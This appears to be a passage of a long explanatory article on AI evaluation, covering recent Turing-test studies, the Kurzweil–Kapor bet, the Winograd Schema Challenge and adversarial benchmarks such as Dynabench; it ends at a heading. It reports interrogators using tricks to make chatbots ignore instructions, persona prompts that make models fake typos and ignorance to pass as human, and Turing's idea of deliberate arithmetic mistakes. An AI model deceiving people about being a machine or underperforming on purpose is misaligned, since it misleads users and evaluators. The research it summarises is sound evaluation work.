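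GPT-4.5's results differ less between the groups. According to Temtsin and colleagues' counts, students identified it correctly in 31% of 107 games and Prolific participants in 24% of 147. The gap is in the same direction as LLaMA's but is only 7 points, a little over one standard error. Both groups picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. Changing the interrogators therefore changed the verdict on LLaMA, which was close to the threshold for passing, but not on GPT-4.5, the stronger system.

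### Small talk and strange remarks

Most interrogators made little use of the freedom Turing gave them. They often made small talk or asked about opinions, feelings and personal experiences. According to Jones and Bergen's preprint, interrogators were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried tricks meant to make a chatbot ignore its instructions, but few did either.

*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that interrogators judged contestants to be human because they made small spelling mistakes, didn't know something, or answered directly in an informal tone. A persona prompt can get a model to imitate all of these traits.

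Turing expected something like this. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks the contestant to add 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the contestant answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing said elsewhere in the paper that a machine could make arithmetical mistakes on purpose to avoid giving itself away.

Rahimov and colleagues found similar habits among people who earned a bonus for being right. In one condition with 31 games, 11 were mainly about the weather, and interrogators got about 73% of those right. They did slightly better with rarer topics such as humour and logic, but these came up in only about six games, far too few to show which questions work.

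### More time, another model, another verdict

Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study had only five minutes to share between two conversations. Rahimov and colleagues point out that the median conversation had about eight messages, four from each side. Jones and Bergen therefore ran the game again with 15 minutes per round. They recruited 205 new people from Prolific, who played 396 games, and used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the persona prompt, interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMA-3.1 in 56%. They picked ELIZA in 17%.

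Comparing GPT-4.5's 73% with GPT-5's 59% doesn't isolate the effect of extra time, because the model changed as well. LLaMA allows a better comparison because it was in both studies. Among Prolific participants, its score fell from 65% to 56% in the longer games. Its overall score was 56% in both studies, but the first figure includes students, while the longer games used only Prolific participants. With 396 games spread over at least three systems, a drop of that size could still be chance. Extra time may have helped the interrogators somewhat, but not enough to make them reliable.

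Temtsin and colleagues reached the opposite verdict when they followed Turing's description as closely as they could. They ran the test in person at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with the interrogator in one room and the contestants in another. Everyone practised with the chat program first. Games had no time limit, and each person played only one. The researchers excluded people with expertise in computing, following a remark Turing made in 1952. The interrogator correctly identified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games.

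They also ran Turing's original game between a man and a woman. Interrogators identified the contestants correctly in 16 of 37 games, so the men fooled them in 57%. On this reading of Turing, a machine passes if it fools interrogators at least as often as the men do. GPT-4-Turbo, at 3%, fell far short. Jones and Bergen's 73% for GPT-4.5 would pass, and their 56% for LLaMA would be just below the threshold. However, a threshold based on 37 games is very uncertain, and Jones and Bergen's results came from different interrogators.

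Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other studies found that machines passed. Their own interrogators took a median of 12 minutes, and only four of the 74 games of both kinds ended within five minutes. Game length didn't predict whether the interrogator was right, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because interrogators made only one mistake about the machine, which left almost no errors to predict.

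The model and its instructions are a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was an old model by 2026. Its prompt told it to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences", and formality is one of the signs by which people recognise a machine. The prompt also asked for frequent grammatical mistakes, which must have made its style odd. GPT-4o with the basic prompt lost 79% of its games under Jones and Bergen's five-minute rules, so GPT-4-Turbo would probably have lost under those rules too.

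GPT-4o did far better when instructed to write casually and make spelling mistakes. Temtsin and colleagues report that interrogators correctly identified it in 24% of 63 games in a version of the test with one contestant at a time. The Canterbury result is good evidence about GPT-4-Turbo with a formal prompt, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.5 with its persona would fail without a time limit, a combination nobody has tested.

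Rahimov and colleagues avoided this confusion by testing the same model, the very small Llama 3.2 1B, in two formats with different rules. The simple format was a single two-minute chat. The enhanced format had two chats side by side for five minutes, a quiz to screen out inattentive people, and a bonus that doubled the pay if the interrogator was right.

| Instructions to the model | Simple format, correct | Enhanced format, correct |
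|---|---|---|
| No special prompt | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| Humanlike prompt | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

Interrogators did about 25 points better in the enhanced format with either prompt. But several things changed at once, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the second chat, the extra time, the quiz or the money made the difference.

The simple format also makes the two columns hard to compare, because the hidden contestant was always a machine. An interrogator who suspected everybody would have scored 100%, and one who trusted everybody would have scored zero, even if neither could tell people from machines. When a human and a machine are side by side, habitual suspicion doesn't help, because the interrogator has to choose between them. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the scoring rather than from better judgement. The enhanced score for the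 humanlike prompt is still informative by itself, since it shows that even a tiny model fooled paid and screened interrogators in 9 of 31 games.

### Asking questions and reading the answers

If the point of the Turing test is live questioning, people who ask the questions should be better at telling humans from machines than people who only read the conversation afterwards. The San Diego group tested this in two studies and got different results.

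In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had 109 undergraduates judge 500 transcripts from earlier Turing tests. The undergraduates were right 48.6% of the time, no better than chance, while the original interrogators had been right 64.8% of the time. But the interrogators had been recruited through social media, so the 16-point gap could reflect differences between the two groups of people rather than the difference between questioning a witness and reading a transcript.

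In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi and colleagues repeated the comparison, drawing interrogators and readers from the same student population over the same period. Interrogators were right 64% of the time and readers 60%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The second study is better designed, so most of the earlier gap probably came from the difference in population. The results are still consistent with some advantage from asking questions, perhaps as much as ten points. Interrogators did 7 points better than readers when the contestant was a machine, and slightly worse when it was a person.

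This doesn't mean that improvised questions are useless, because the readers saw the answers to them and so got most of the benefit. They couldn't choose the next question or notice how long a reply took. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the interrogators may not have known which questions would be most revealing, or that even good questions reveal little about current models.

The transcripts also help separate two reasons evaluators disagree in a live test: they may ask different questions, or they may judge the same answers differently. Readers of a transcript see the same words as the original interrogator, yet in the second study they reached the opposite verdict 32% of the time. Readers and interrogators agreed even less in the first study, on 55% of verdicts, perhaps because people from different backgrounds have different ideas of how a machine talks.

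Other evidence suggests that the purpose of the conversation matters. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) reports a much larger study, with 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In most of these tests, a judge looked at an image caption, an associated word or a finished conversation and said whether it came from a person or a machine, without interrogating either. For conversations, the study's preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, reports that judges correctly identified 66% of human contributions and 47% of machine contributions.

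The same team then built a phone app in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo live. The judges were right every time, even when the human contestants tried to pass as machines. These judges were trying to identify the machine, whereas the people in the recorded conversations had only been chatting about set topics such as films and sport. But the machine also sometimes refused a question and stated that it was an AI, and its reply times and lengths differed from those of people typing on phones.

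When the team replaced GPT-3.5-Turbo with LLaMA-3-70B and removed the new model's safeguards, 28 judges in 188 games no longer scored perfectly, although they did better as the conversations grew longer. Live questioning had worked so well before partly because GPT-3.5-Turbo had features that its developers could remove.

### Better judges, human and artificial

Better interrogators may be hard to find or train. In *Judging the Judges*, people who said they knew a lot about language models, or used them often, were no more accurate than others. They also didn't improve as they worked through 50 transcripts without being told the answers.

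Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues found that 33 AI experts recognised machine-made text more often than other people did, but were no better at recognising text by humans. A practice round with feedback brought no statistically significant gain, and gender and education made no clear difference. So the gap between Jones and Bergen's two groups is hard to attribute to any general quality that an organiser could select for, and shared local knowledge remains one of the better explanations.

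Language models have mostly been poor judges. In *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4o judged 49% of the transcripts correctly and called 81% of all contestants human. More recently, *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that seven chatbots acting as judges identified only three AI participants in 98 tests.

Simple programs can do much better than people. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues trained a standard statistical classifier to separate human from machine answers. *Can You Spot the Bot?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that the gap was widest for one-word associations, where the classifier identified 91% of the machine answers and people identified 47%. In conversations, the classifier identified 67% of machine contributions from single sentences, while people who had read the whole exchange identified 47%.

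However, the classifiers had learned from far more examples than the people had. When the team trained them on only as many examples as people had seen with feedback, people did better on captions, the classifier did better on word associations, and the two were about equal on conversations. The conversation classifiers also did worse on text from a model missing from their training data, falling slightly below human judges. A trained classifier may therefore be very good at judging known systems but mediocre at judging new ones, which are usually the ones people want to test.

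Turing wanted judges without expertise in machines, while Rahimov and colleagues would use people with experience of detecting them. Ordinary people are the right judges for testing whether a chatbot could fool the public, but the best available judge, even if it's a program, is the right one for testing whether any difference remains between the machine and a person.

### The rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet

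In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a $20,000 bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil said it would. They knew a vague test would lead to an argument about who had won, so they wrote detailed rules in advance.

Three judges each interview four contestants, one machine and three people, by typed messages. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours of questioning. Every judge then labels each contestant as human or machine and ranks all four by how human they seemed. The machine passes if at least two judges call it human and its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people. A committee of three, with one member from each side of the bet, chooses the judges and the human contestants.

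The rules deal with several of the problems in the experiments. Two hours is enough to get past small talk. The ranking protects against lenient judges, because a judge who calls everyone human still has to put the machine somewhere in the order. Each side has a place on the committee, so Kapor's side can object to gullible judges and Kurzweil's to dull human contestants.

They don't fix how good the judges are, only who picks them, and three judges are very few. Imagine a machine that fools each judge independently at the rate LLaMA managed against students, 45%. It would win over at least two of three judges with probability

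$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3,$$

where $p$ is the chance of fooling one judge. That comes to about 43%. At LLaMA's rate against Prolific participants it would be 71%. Real judges with two hours would be harder to fool, and the machine would still have to meet the ranking condition, so these aren't forecasts for the bet. But for a machine near the line, the committee's choice of judges and plain luck could easily decide who gets the money. A panel of thirty judges would reduce the luck, though not the effect of choosing them all from the same kind of people.

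### Imitating a person and standing in for one

Critics object that even with perfect judges, the test would measure imitation rather than intelligence. A machine can lose because it knows too much, or win because it makes typing errors. It also has to deceive the judge, while the human contestant only has to be honest. In the captioning tests by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, models that wrote more accurate captions weren't reliably better at passing as human, and across their study, success at imitation was only weakly related to ordinary measures of performance. Bergen accepts much of this criticism. He said that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that the traits that helped the models win weren't the mathematical and logical abilities he thinks Turing had in mind.

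CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a Cambridge University centre for AI research, describes an article in *Science* which argues that the focus on humanlike intelligence still shapes how people talk about AI, even though researchers mostly stopped using the Turing test as a formal benchmark long ago. According to the article, whether a system can imitate, match or replace a person is the wrong question.

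One reply is that people sometimes need to know how well a machine can imitate a person. A system that passes can take a person's place in a conversation without the other party noticing. Jones and Bergen are interested partly in what this means for fraud and political manipulation, where a machine can do harm without reasoning like a mathematician. The test is more valid for that purpose than most benchmarks, because chatting with a stranger who might be a machine closely resembles the situation that worries people. The persona is also fair, since a fraudster would use one too.

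How well a model can stand in for a person depends on whom it replaces and what the people talking to it know. GPT-4.5 could pass for a stranger for five minutes with people who knew that one of the two contestants was a machine. People outside an experiment usually have no such warning, so they should be easier to fool. A friend or colleague would be much harder to replace, because the people around them share memories and can check what they say. The students in San Diego had only a campus in common, and LLaMA fooled them in 45% of games, compared with 65% for the other participants.

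## The Winograd Schema Challenge: expert-made questions that became a fixed set

In a free conversation, a machine can dodge a question it can't answer. Scientific American reported that when a questioner asked the chatbot Eugene Goostman how many legs a camel has, it replied that it was something between two and four, maybe three, and then changed the subject to the questioner's specialty. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, had complained about this sort of evasion a few years before Goostman's success in London. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, which he published with Davis and Morgenstern in 2012, described the transcripts of the Loebner contest as full of puns, jokes, quotations and emotional outbursts, with hardly any direct answers. It proposed a test with no conversation, in which every question is about what a pronoun refers to and has two possible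 answers.

### One changed word

The best-known example is the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Most readers see at once that "it" means the trophy. If the last word is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. To get both right, a reader seems to need some knowledge of the world, namely that an object won't fit in a container if it is too big or the container is too small. Levesque called such a pair a *Winograd schema*, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained an early example about councilmen and demonstrators.

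The pairing protects against simple tricks. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun would choose the suitcase both times and be right once. Any other trick that relies only on what the two sentences share would also be right once. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so on average these tricks do no better than guessing.

Levesque and his co-authors also set three rules for the writer:

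- People must find the answer obvious. "Frank was pleased when Bill said that he was the winner" fails, because Frank might be pleased about either result.
- Word associations must not give the answer away. If women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, "they" can't be the pills. A racecar that passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast is nearly as bad, since people associate racecars with speed.
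- The question must be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical search through a large body of text would settle it.

The third rule depended on nobody having posted the answers on the web. But the 2012 paper printed dozens of schemas with their answers and linked to more than 100 others. The real test was supposed to use a hidden set.

### Three schemas an hour

Ernest Davis of New York University wrote most of the public schemas in the summer of 2010. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that he worked an hour a day for a month and produced about three schemas an hour. Many promising sentences proved unusable. One said that Tom's books were full of mistakes and that some of "them" were quite worthless or, in the other version, quite foolish. Davis had to drop it because "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than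 "foolish book".

The public collection grew, with contributions from others, to 150 schemas and a standard file of 285 single sentences. Researchers usually report results on the first 273, known as WSC273, so that they can compare new systems with old ones. People get between 92% and 97% of this set right in most tests.

### New questions in 2016

Nuance Communications, a speech-recognition company, sponsored a contest with cash prizes. Entrants could use the public schemas on the contest's website, Commonsense Reasoning, to test their systems while developing them, but the contest itself needed new questions. In *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz explained that writing new schemas every year or two would be too much work. They therefore planned a first round of questions about ambiguous pronouns taken from novels, biographies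 and news stories. Unlike schemas, these questions don't come in pairs. Only systems that scored at least 90% would go on to real schemas.

Six systems attempted the 60 questions of the first round in 2016. The best answered 35 correctly (58%), so there was no second round. Someone flipping a coin on 60 two-way questions would do at least as well about one time in eight.

Most of the other entrants had given their systems only the specific knowledge needed for the published examples. Kocijan and colleagues found it unsurprising that these systems did no better than chance on new examples. So entrants were already preparing for the public questions when no system could handle pronouns of this kind in general.

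### From guessing to 90%

The first system to beat guessing on all of WSC273 scored 57.1% in 2018, according to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020). The system turned each sentence into search queries and looked for evidence in the results. Language models soon scored higher. One simple way to use a language model is to replace the pronoun with each candidate noun and see to which version the model assigns the higher probability.

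Most of the scores below come from Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*; GPT-3's comes from Kocijan and colleagues' 2022 paper.

| Year | System | Extra training on similar questions | WSC273 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules and web search | None | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Several language models combined | None | 63.8% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | None | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT | 1,886 questions by students | 72.2% |
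| 2019 | RoBERTa | 1,886 questions by students | 83.1% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | About 40,000 questions by paid online workers | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | None | 88.3% |

RoBERTa is an improved version of BERT, trained on more data. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa raised the score by 11 points with the same practice questions, and using a much larger practice set raised it by another 7. Practice helped, but GPT-3 scored almost as high without any.

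### Faults in the questions

Some schemas broke the challenge's rules because they could be solved by word association. Trichelair and colleagues, whose work both reviews describe, found 37 of these among the 273 questions. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired, which suggests the roof because people don't repair trees.

These 37 questions could explain the early scores but not the later ones. A system that answered all of them correctly and guessed the rest would score about 57% on average, the same as the 2018 result. RoBERTa, which scored 90.1%, must have answered at least 209 (89%) of the other 236 correctly.

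The training data overlapped with the test too. In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) searched models' training data for sentences resembling each question. They found similar sentences for 252 of the 273 questions in the data used for one version of RoBERTa. The model got 91.7% of those questions right, against 85.7% of the remaining 21. That gap is weak evidence that the overlap helped, since one more correct answer among the 21 would have nearly closed it. BERT scored about 10 points higher on the 53 questions that overlapped with its training data than on the rest.

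Exact copies of the questions in the training data turned out to be of little use, because a sentence like "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy" is just as ambiguous there as in the test. A sentence about someone who couldn't lift Melissa because *she* was so heavy is more helpful, because the pronoun shows who was heavy, but a search for verbatim copies would miss it. Emami and colleagues caution that the overlapping questions may also have been easier for some other reason. The models still did far better than chance on the rest, and their ranking didn't change.

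Small changes in wording could also lower scores. In 131 of the questions, the two names can be swapped, which should reverse the answer. Several language models did worse after the swap, while the search-based system from 2018 was unaffected. Other researchers lowered scores by changing tense or gender, or by substituting synonyms.

### Filtering out the easy ones

Sakaguchi and colleagues tried to fix these problems with a bigger set and an automatic filter. Online workers wrote 77,000 questions in pairs, and other workers checked them, which left 53,000. The team used 6,000 of these to train RoBERTa, then used it to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers. From those numbers alone, 64 very simple classifiers tried to predict the answers. If at least three quarters of the predictions for a question were right, the question probably contained an unintended clue to its answer,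 and the filter could remove it. The filter removed up to 500 such questions per round and stopped when it found fewer than 500.

One discarded question was about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting. "Loved" and "exciting" are both positive words, so a program can match the two and conclude that "them" means the balls without knowing anything about monkeys.

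On the filtered test, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%. But RoBERTa reached that score only after training on about 41,000 questions, most of which the filter had removed. When trained on only the 9,248 filtered training questions, it did no better than chance. The size of the training set can't be the main reason, because training on about 10,000 questions drawn from the full collection brought it to 74.7%. RoBERTa must have learned something from the rejected questions that also worked on the filtered ones. The filter may have missed a pattern, or easy examples may be better for learning a task.

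The filter didn't protect the set for long, as another model had scored 91% by 2021. Kocijan and colleagues also found poor questions among those that passed the filter, including one in which square tablecloths won't cover round tables because "the tablecloths" are square. By their count, more than half of the filtered questions had lost their partner sentence, so they lacked the protection that the pairs were meant to give.

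### The same sentences in other words

In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) rewrote WinoGrande's 1,267 validation questions so that the missing noun came at the end, and dropped faulty or doubtful ones. They did the same for 100 questions from WSC273 and 100 from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers had never been public. Every model did worse on the rewritten validation questions. The table gives scores before and after rewriting for five of the models.

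| Model | WinoGrande validation | WinoGrande test sample | WSC273 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 78% → 70% | 79% → 70% | 88% → 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% → 68% | 73% → 64% | 86% → 58% |
| OPT 66B | 69% → 58% | 71% → 52% | 82% → 58% |
| Llama 1 30B | 76% → 64% | 74% → 62% | 92% → 62% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% → 52% | 61% → 60% | 79% → 49% |

Memorisation explains little of the drop on WinoGrande. Pythia's training data contained none of the validation questions, yet Pythia 12B's score still fell by 11 points. Llama 1's training data contained 22 of the questions, but the Llama 1 models did not do significantly better on those 22.

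A change in the scoring may explain more. In the original format, the program compares how probable the same words are after each noun, such as "is too big" after "the trophy" and after "the suitcase". In the rewritten format, the noun comes last, so the program compares the probabilities of "trophy" and "suitcase". A model can then go wrong just because one noun is a more common word. Gevers and colleagues suggest that the new scoring is the better measure and could account for the drop. If so, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewording.

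The scoring changed for all three sets, however, and scores on WSC273 fell much more than the others, by 22 to 30 points in these five models. This would be expected if the models had learned the famous sentences from the web. The evidence isn't conclusive, because samples of 100 are small and the WSC273 scores started higher, which left them more room to fall. All of these models are also well behind the current frontier.

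### Whether the scores showed common sense

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's original proposers, concluded that systems had beaten the challenge without acquiring common sense. They had assumed that because people use knowledge of the world to work out a pronoun, a machine would have to too. They also point out that the schemas cover little of common sense. Only one deals with reasoning about what other people believe, and there is almost nothing about crafts such as knitting. A model trained on pronoun questions might use the fact about trophies and suitcases only to answer those questions. Models that picked the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation for their choice.

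Some people had expected this. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that clever engineers would find tricks for solving this one narrow problem without addressing understanding.

Before the scores rose, Davis had a different view of what success would mean. In *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2015), he thought it extremely unlikely that statistical methods would resolve hard pronouns in general, but wrote that if they did, "I would be ready to believe that they suffice for intelligence generally." The 2012 paper also allowed entrants to use statistical methods. On this reading, the test worked, and its makers rejected the result because it came from a method they hadn't expected to succeed.

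The performance of current models supports Davis's 2015 view, at least as a prediction about the method. The 2022 paper supported its case with failures of systems that are now old. Later language models can do much more than resolve pronouns, and the best now solve nearly all the bug reports in the repaired SWE-bench Pro. But this doesn't show that RoBERTa had common sense in 2019. Its 90% score was a poor guide to what it could do outside the test, though a fairly good early sign of what larger models trained on more text would do later. GPT-3's 88.3% is harder to dismiss than RoBERTa's score because GPT-3 had no special training, and Kocijan and colleagues accept that one of the main critiques they cite applies only to systems that did.

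Chatbots have also brought a human evaluator back into a test designed to work without one. When Davis considered one of ChatGPT's answers wrong, Saraswat replied that it wasn't hard to prompt the chatbot to the other conclusion. Davis counts a schema as solved only if the system answers the plain question correctly, even if other prompts would lead it to the right answer.

### What a hidden set could and couldn't protect

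Secrecy would have prevented some of this, but probably not the high scores. GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tests, included a version of the challenge that used previously unreleased schemas. At first, systems based on BERT did no better than the 65% or so that a program would score by always giving the most common answer. By June 2019 a group of RoBERTa models had reached 89%. They couldn't have memorised those questions, but they had been trained on hundreds of published ones of the same kind.

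Davis could apply his expertise only while writing the schemas, because they couldn't change afterwards. He had made them hard for the methods of 2010, when people checked for word associations by comparing numbers of Google results. Developers then had years to build systems that picked up subtler patterns, and anyone could commission thousands of similar schemas to train on. An examiner in conversation could have noticed that a system had become good at pronouns and asked about something else, such as how to get the trophy home.

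In 2015 Davis considered adding follow-up questions but decided against it. The test would have lost its simple score and become harder for people, and he couldn't think of a good follow-up for some schemas. By 2022 he and his co-authors thought that probing a system interactively might be a better way to test common sense. They also admitted that if they had made systems explain their answers, they would probably be writing about how hard the explanations were to grade.

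## Dynabench and adversarial question writing: tests written to make a model fail

In adversarial question writing, the writer tries each question on a current model, sees its answer immediately, and keeps rewording the question until the model makes a mistake. The people who wrote questions for the Winograd Schema Challenge had to guess what future systems would find hard. In 2021, researchers at Facebook and several universities described Dynabench, a public website for adversarial question writing. They were worried about how quickly fixed test sets became saturated, as GLUE, a collection that included a version of the Winograd challenge, had within a year. They hoped that questions aimed at a model's actual weaknesses would stay useful for longer, and that training on them would produce better models.

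### One round of the loop

Dynabench's first task continued an earlier project, Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which Nie and colleagues published in 2020. NLI stands for natural language inference. A system reads a passage and a statement, and says whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. A round went roughly like this:

1. A paid online worker received a passage and one of the three answers, say "contradicts".
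2. The worker wrote a statement for which that answer was correct, and the model gave its own answer.
3. If the model was right, the worker could try again. If it was wrong, the worker could explain what might have misled it.
4. Other people checked that the questions that had fooled the model were sound.
5. The researchers trained a stronger model, using the new questions as well as older data, and started the next round against it.

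Suppose the passage says that a museum opened in 1931 and closed for repairs from 1940 to 1946. A worker who needs a contradiction might write that visitors could see the collection throughout the Second World War. The statement shares few words with the passage, and recognizing the contradiction requires knowing when the war took place. If the model answers "leaves it open" and the checkers agree with the worker, the model's answer counts as a confirmed error.

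ANLI had three rounds. The first targeted a single BERT model trained on two older NLI collections. The second and third targeted groups of RoBERTa models also trained on fact-checking claims and ANLI's earlier questions. As the targets improved, the workers succeeded less often. *Dynabench* reports that the rate of confirmed errors fell below one in ten in the later rounds.

The questions that fooled the targets were hard for other models too. Models that scored above 90% on the older collections couldn't exceed 50% on rounds two and three, where guessing would get about a third right. GPT-3, given a few examples, scored barely better than guessing.

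Dynabench added a fourth NLI round and three more tasks. By the time of the 2021 paper, people had confirmed the following shares of all collected examples as model errors:

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Confirmed model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
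| Detecting hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

These rates don't show which tasks are harder, because the models and the writing conditions differed. The first rate also seems inconsistent with ANLI's rate of less than one in ten, probably because the two count attempts differently. For hate speech, the researchers used hired, trained analysts instead of online workers, which may partly explain why its rate is the highest in the table.

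Questions confirmed to fool a model cost more to collect than ordinary ones, because many attempts fail and other people have to check the successes. An ANLI example cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for the two older collections. *Dynabench* calls the extra expense a bet that such questions will stay useful for longer, and expects the cost to rise as models get harder to fool.

### How a test can be unfair to its target

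Choosing questions because one model fails them makes that model look worse than an equally good model. For example, models A and B might each score 80% on 1,000 questions, with 40 questions that both fail, 160 that only A fails, and 160 that only B fails. On a new test made up of the 200 questions A failed, A scores 0% and B, which failed only 40 of them, scores 80%.

B would also have scored 0% if it had made exactly the same mistakes as A. The gap between their scores depends on how much their mistakes overlap, so it is weak evidence of which is more able. *Dynabench* recommends using several different models as targets, so that a question has to exploit a weakness they share. Its fourth NLI round used two models with different designs.

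In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect with 18 models. Most of their experiments used a version of WinoGrande's automatic filter, which removes easy questions. They applied it to four existing test sets, each time with a different model as the adversary (RoBERTa's role in WinoGrande), and then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

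Filtering with stronger adversaries left harder questions. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full version of MNLI, one of the older NLI collections. On the questions left after filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%. The models' ranking also changed with the adversary, even when Phang and colleagues ignored models related to the adversary. A model built on the same pretrained network as the adversary did especially badly.

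The rankings may have changed because each adversary favours some models over others, or because the remaining questions are so hard that all the models are close to guessing. On the two NLI sets, filtering with strong adversaries left scores between about 35% and 45%, a range narrow enough for a few lucky answers to move a model several places. On the two sets of common-sense questions, where most scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to score higher, though the exact order varied. This suggests that noise caused a good part of the changes in ranking on the NLI sets, but it doesn't explain why scores fell more for models related to the adversary than for others.

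Phang and colleagues also found that the filter kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators had disagreed. People can reasonably read a sentence in different ways, so the labels on these questions aren't necessarily wrong. But if a test consists largely of such questions, a model may score highest just because its answers match the majority's reading.

Phang and colleagues had much less evidence about questions written by people. On ANLI and a similar set called AdversarialQA, scores fell for every model and seemed to fall further for the target models, but two sets were too few to show how large or general the unfairness was. *Dynabench* expressed less concern about ANLI because results hadn't differed dramatically between models. Both views could be right if the models of the time mostly made the same mistakes.

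### Why progress can stall after three rounds

Supporters of alternating between data collection and training expected each round to produce a better model. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) analyzed mathematically what happens as the rounds continue in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*.

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of all the questions that matter, and $\mathcal{D}_0$ the distribution in the initial collection. In round $t$, developers train a model $h_t$ on the current mixture $\mathcal{D}_t$. Writers then find questions that $h_t$ gets wrong. Call their distribution $\overline{\mathcal{D}}_t$. The next mixture is

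$$\mathcal{D}_{t+1} = \text{mix}(\mathcal{D}_0, \overline{\mathcal{D}}_0, \overline{\mathcal{D}}_1, \ldots, \overline{\mathcal{D}}_t).$$

The main result rests on these assumptions:

- Developers always get the error on the current mixture down to a small share $\epsilon$, but no guarantee goes below that.
- Writers find a fair sample of all the model's errors, including the obscure ones.
- Every question has one correct label, and some model of the permitted kind could answer everything correctly.
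- The final system takes a majority vote among the models from the different rounds.

The second assumption is very generous, since real writers find only the errors they think to look for. Shirali and colleagues point out that this makes their negative results stronger.

A short calculation shows why the first three rounds help. Assume that the initial collection matches $\mathcal{D}$ and that every part of a mixture has equal weight. The first model is wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of all questions. Half of the second model's training mixture consists of questions the first model got wrong. The second model gets at most $\epsilon$ of the whole mixture wrong, so it gets at most $2\epsilon$ of that half wrong. The two models are therefore wrong together on at most $2\epsilon \times \epsilon = 2\epsilon^2$ of all questions.

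The third model's mixture has three parts, so it repeats at most $3\epsilon$ of the first model's errors and $3\epsilon$ of the second's. The second model may be wrong on up to $2\epsilon$ of all questions, so the overlaps are at most $3\epsilon^2$ and $6\epsilon^2$. A majority vote fails only when at least two of the three models fail, which gives

$$2\epsilon^2 + 3\epsilon^2 + 6\epsilon^2 = 11\epsilon^2.$$

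If each round allows an error of 1%, the vote is wrong at most 0.11% of the time. The guarantee weakens if the initial collection differs a lot from the questions that matter.

Past this point, more rounds may not help. Shirali and colleagues prove that for sufficiently flexible families of models, there are cases in which the error never falls below the order of $\epsilon^2$, regardless of the number of rounds or how the organisers weight the mixture. The cause is forgetting, in which a model again fails questions that an earlier round had dealt with. After 99 rounds of equal mixing, the mixture has 100 parts, so a model with a permitted error of 1% could fail one entire part and still meet its target.

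The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't predict that every benchmark will stall in its fourth round. But in simulations on two popular datasets, Shirali and colleagues found that progress could stop after a few rounds in practice too. As a partial safeguard, *Dynabench* had already suggested testing each new model on the latest questions, every earlier round, and good fixed sets.

Label noise makes the problem worse. If 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong label, and a model answers those 20 correctly but gets 80 others wrong, a writer looking for disagreements between the model and the labels will find 100, a fifth of them caused by bad labels. If training reduces the model's real errors to 5, the writer will find 25 disagreements, 80% of them caused by bad labels. The share of bad labels among the collected questions therefore rises as the model improves. Human checkers can remove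 plain mistakes, but they can't settle questions on which careful people disagree.

Shirali and colleagues also studied a two-level design, in which organisers run several loops, combine the resulting models and feed them into another loop. This design lowers the guaranteed error to the order of $\epsilon^3$ but multiplies the work, and the researchers doubt that anyone could manage many more levels.

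### Whether training on adversarial questions helped

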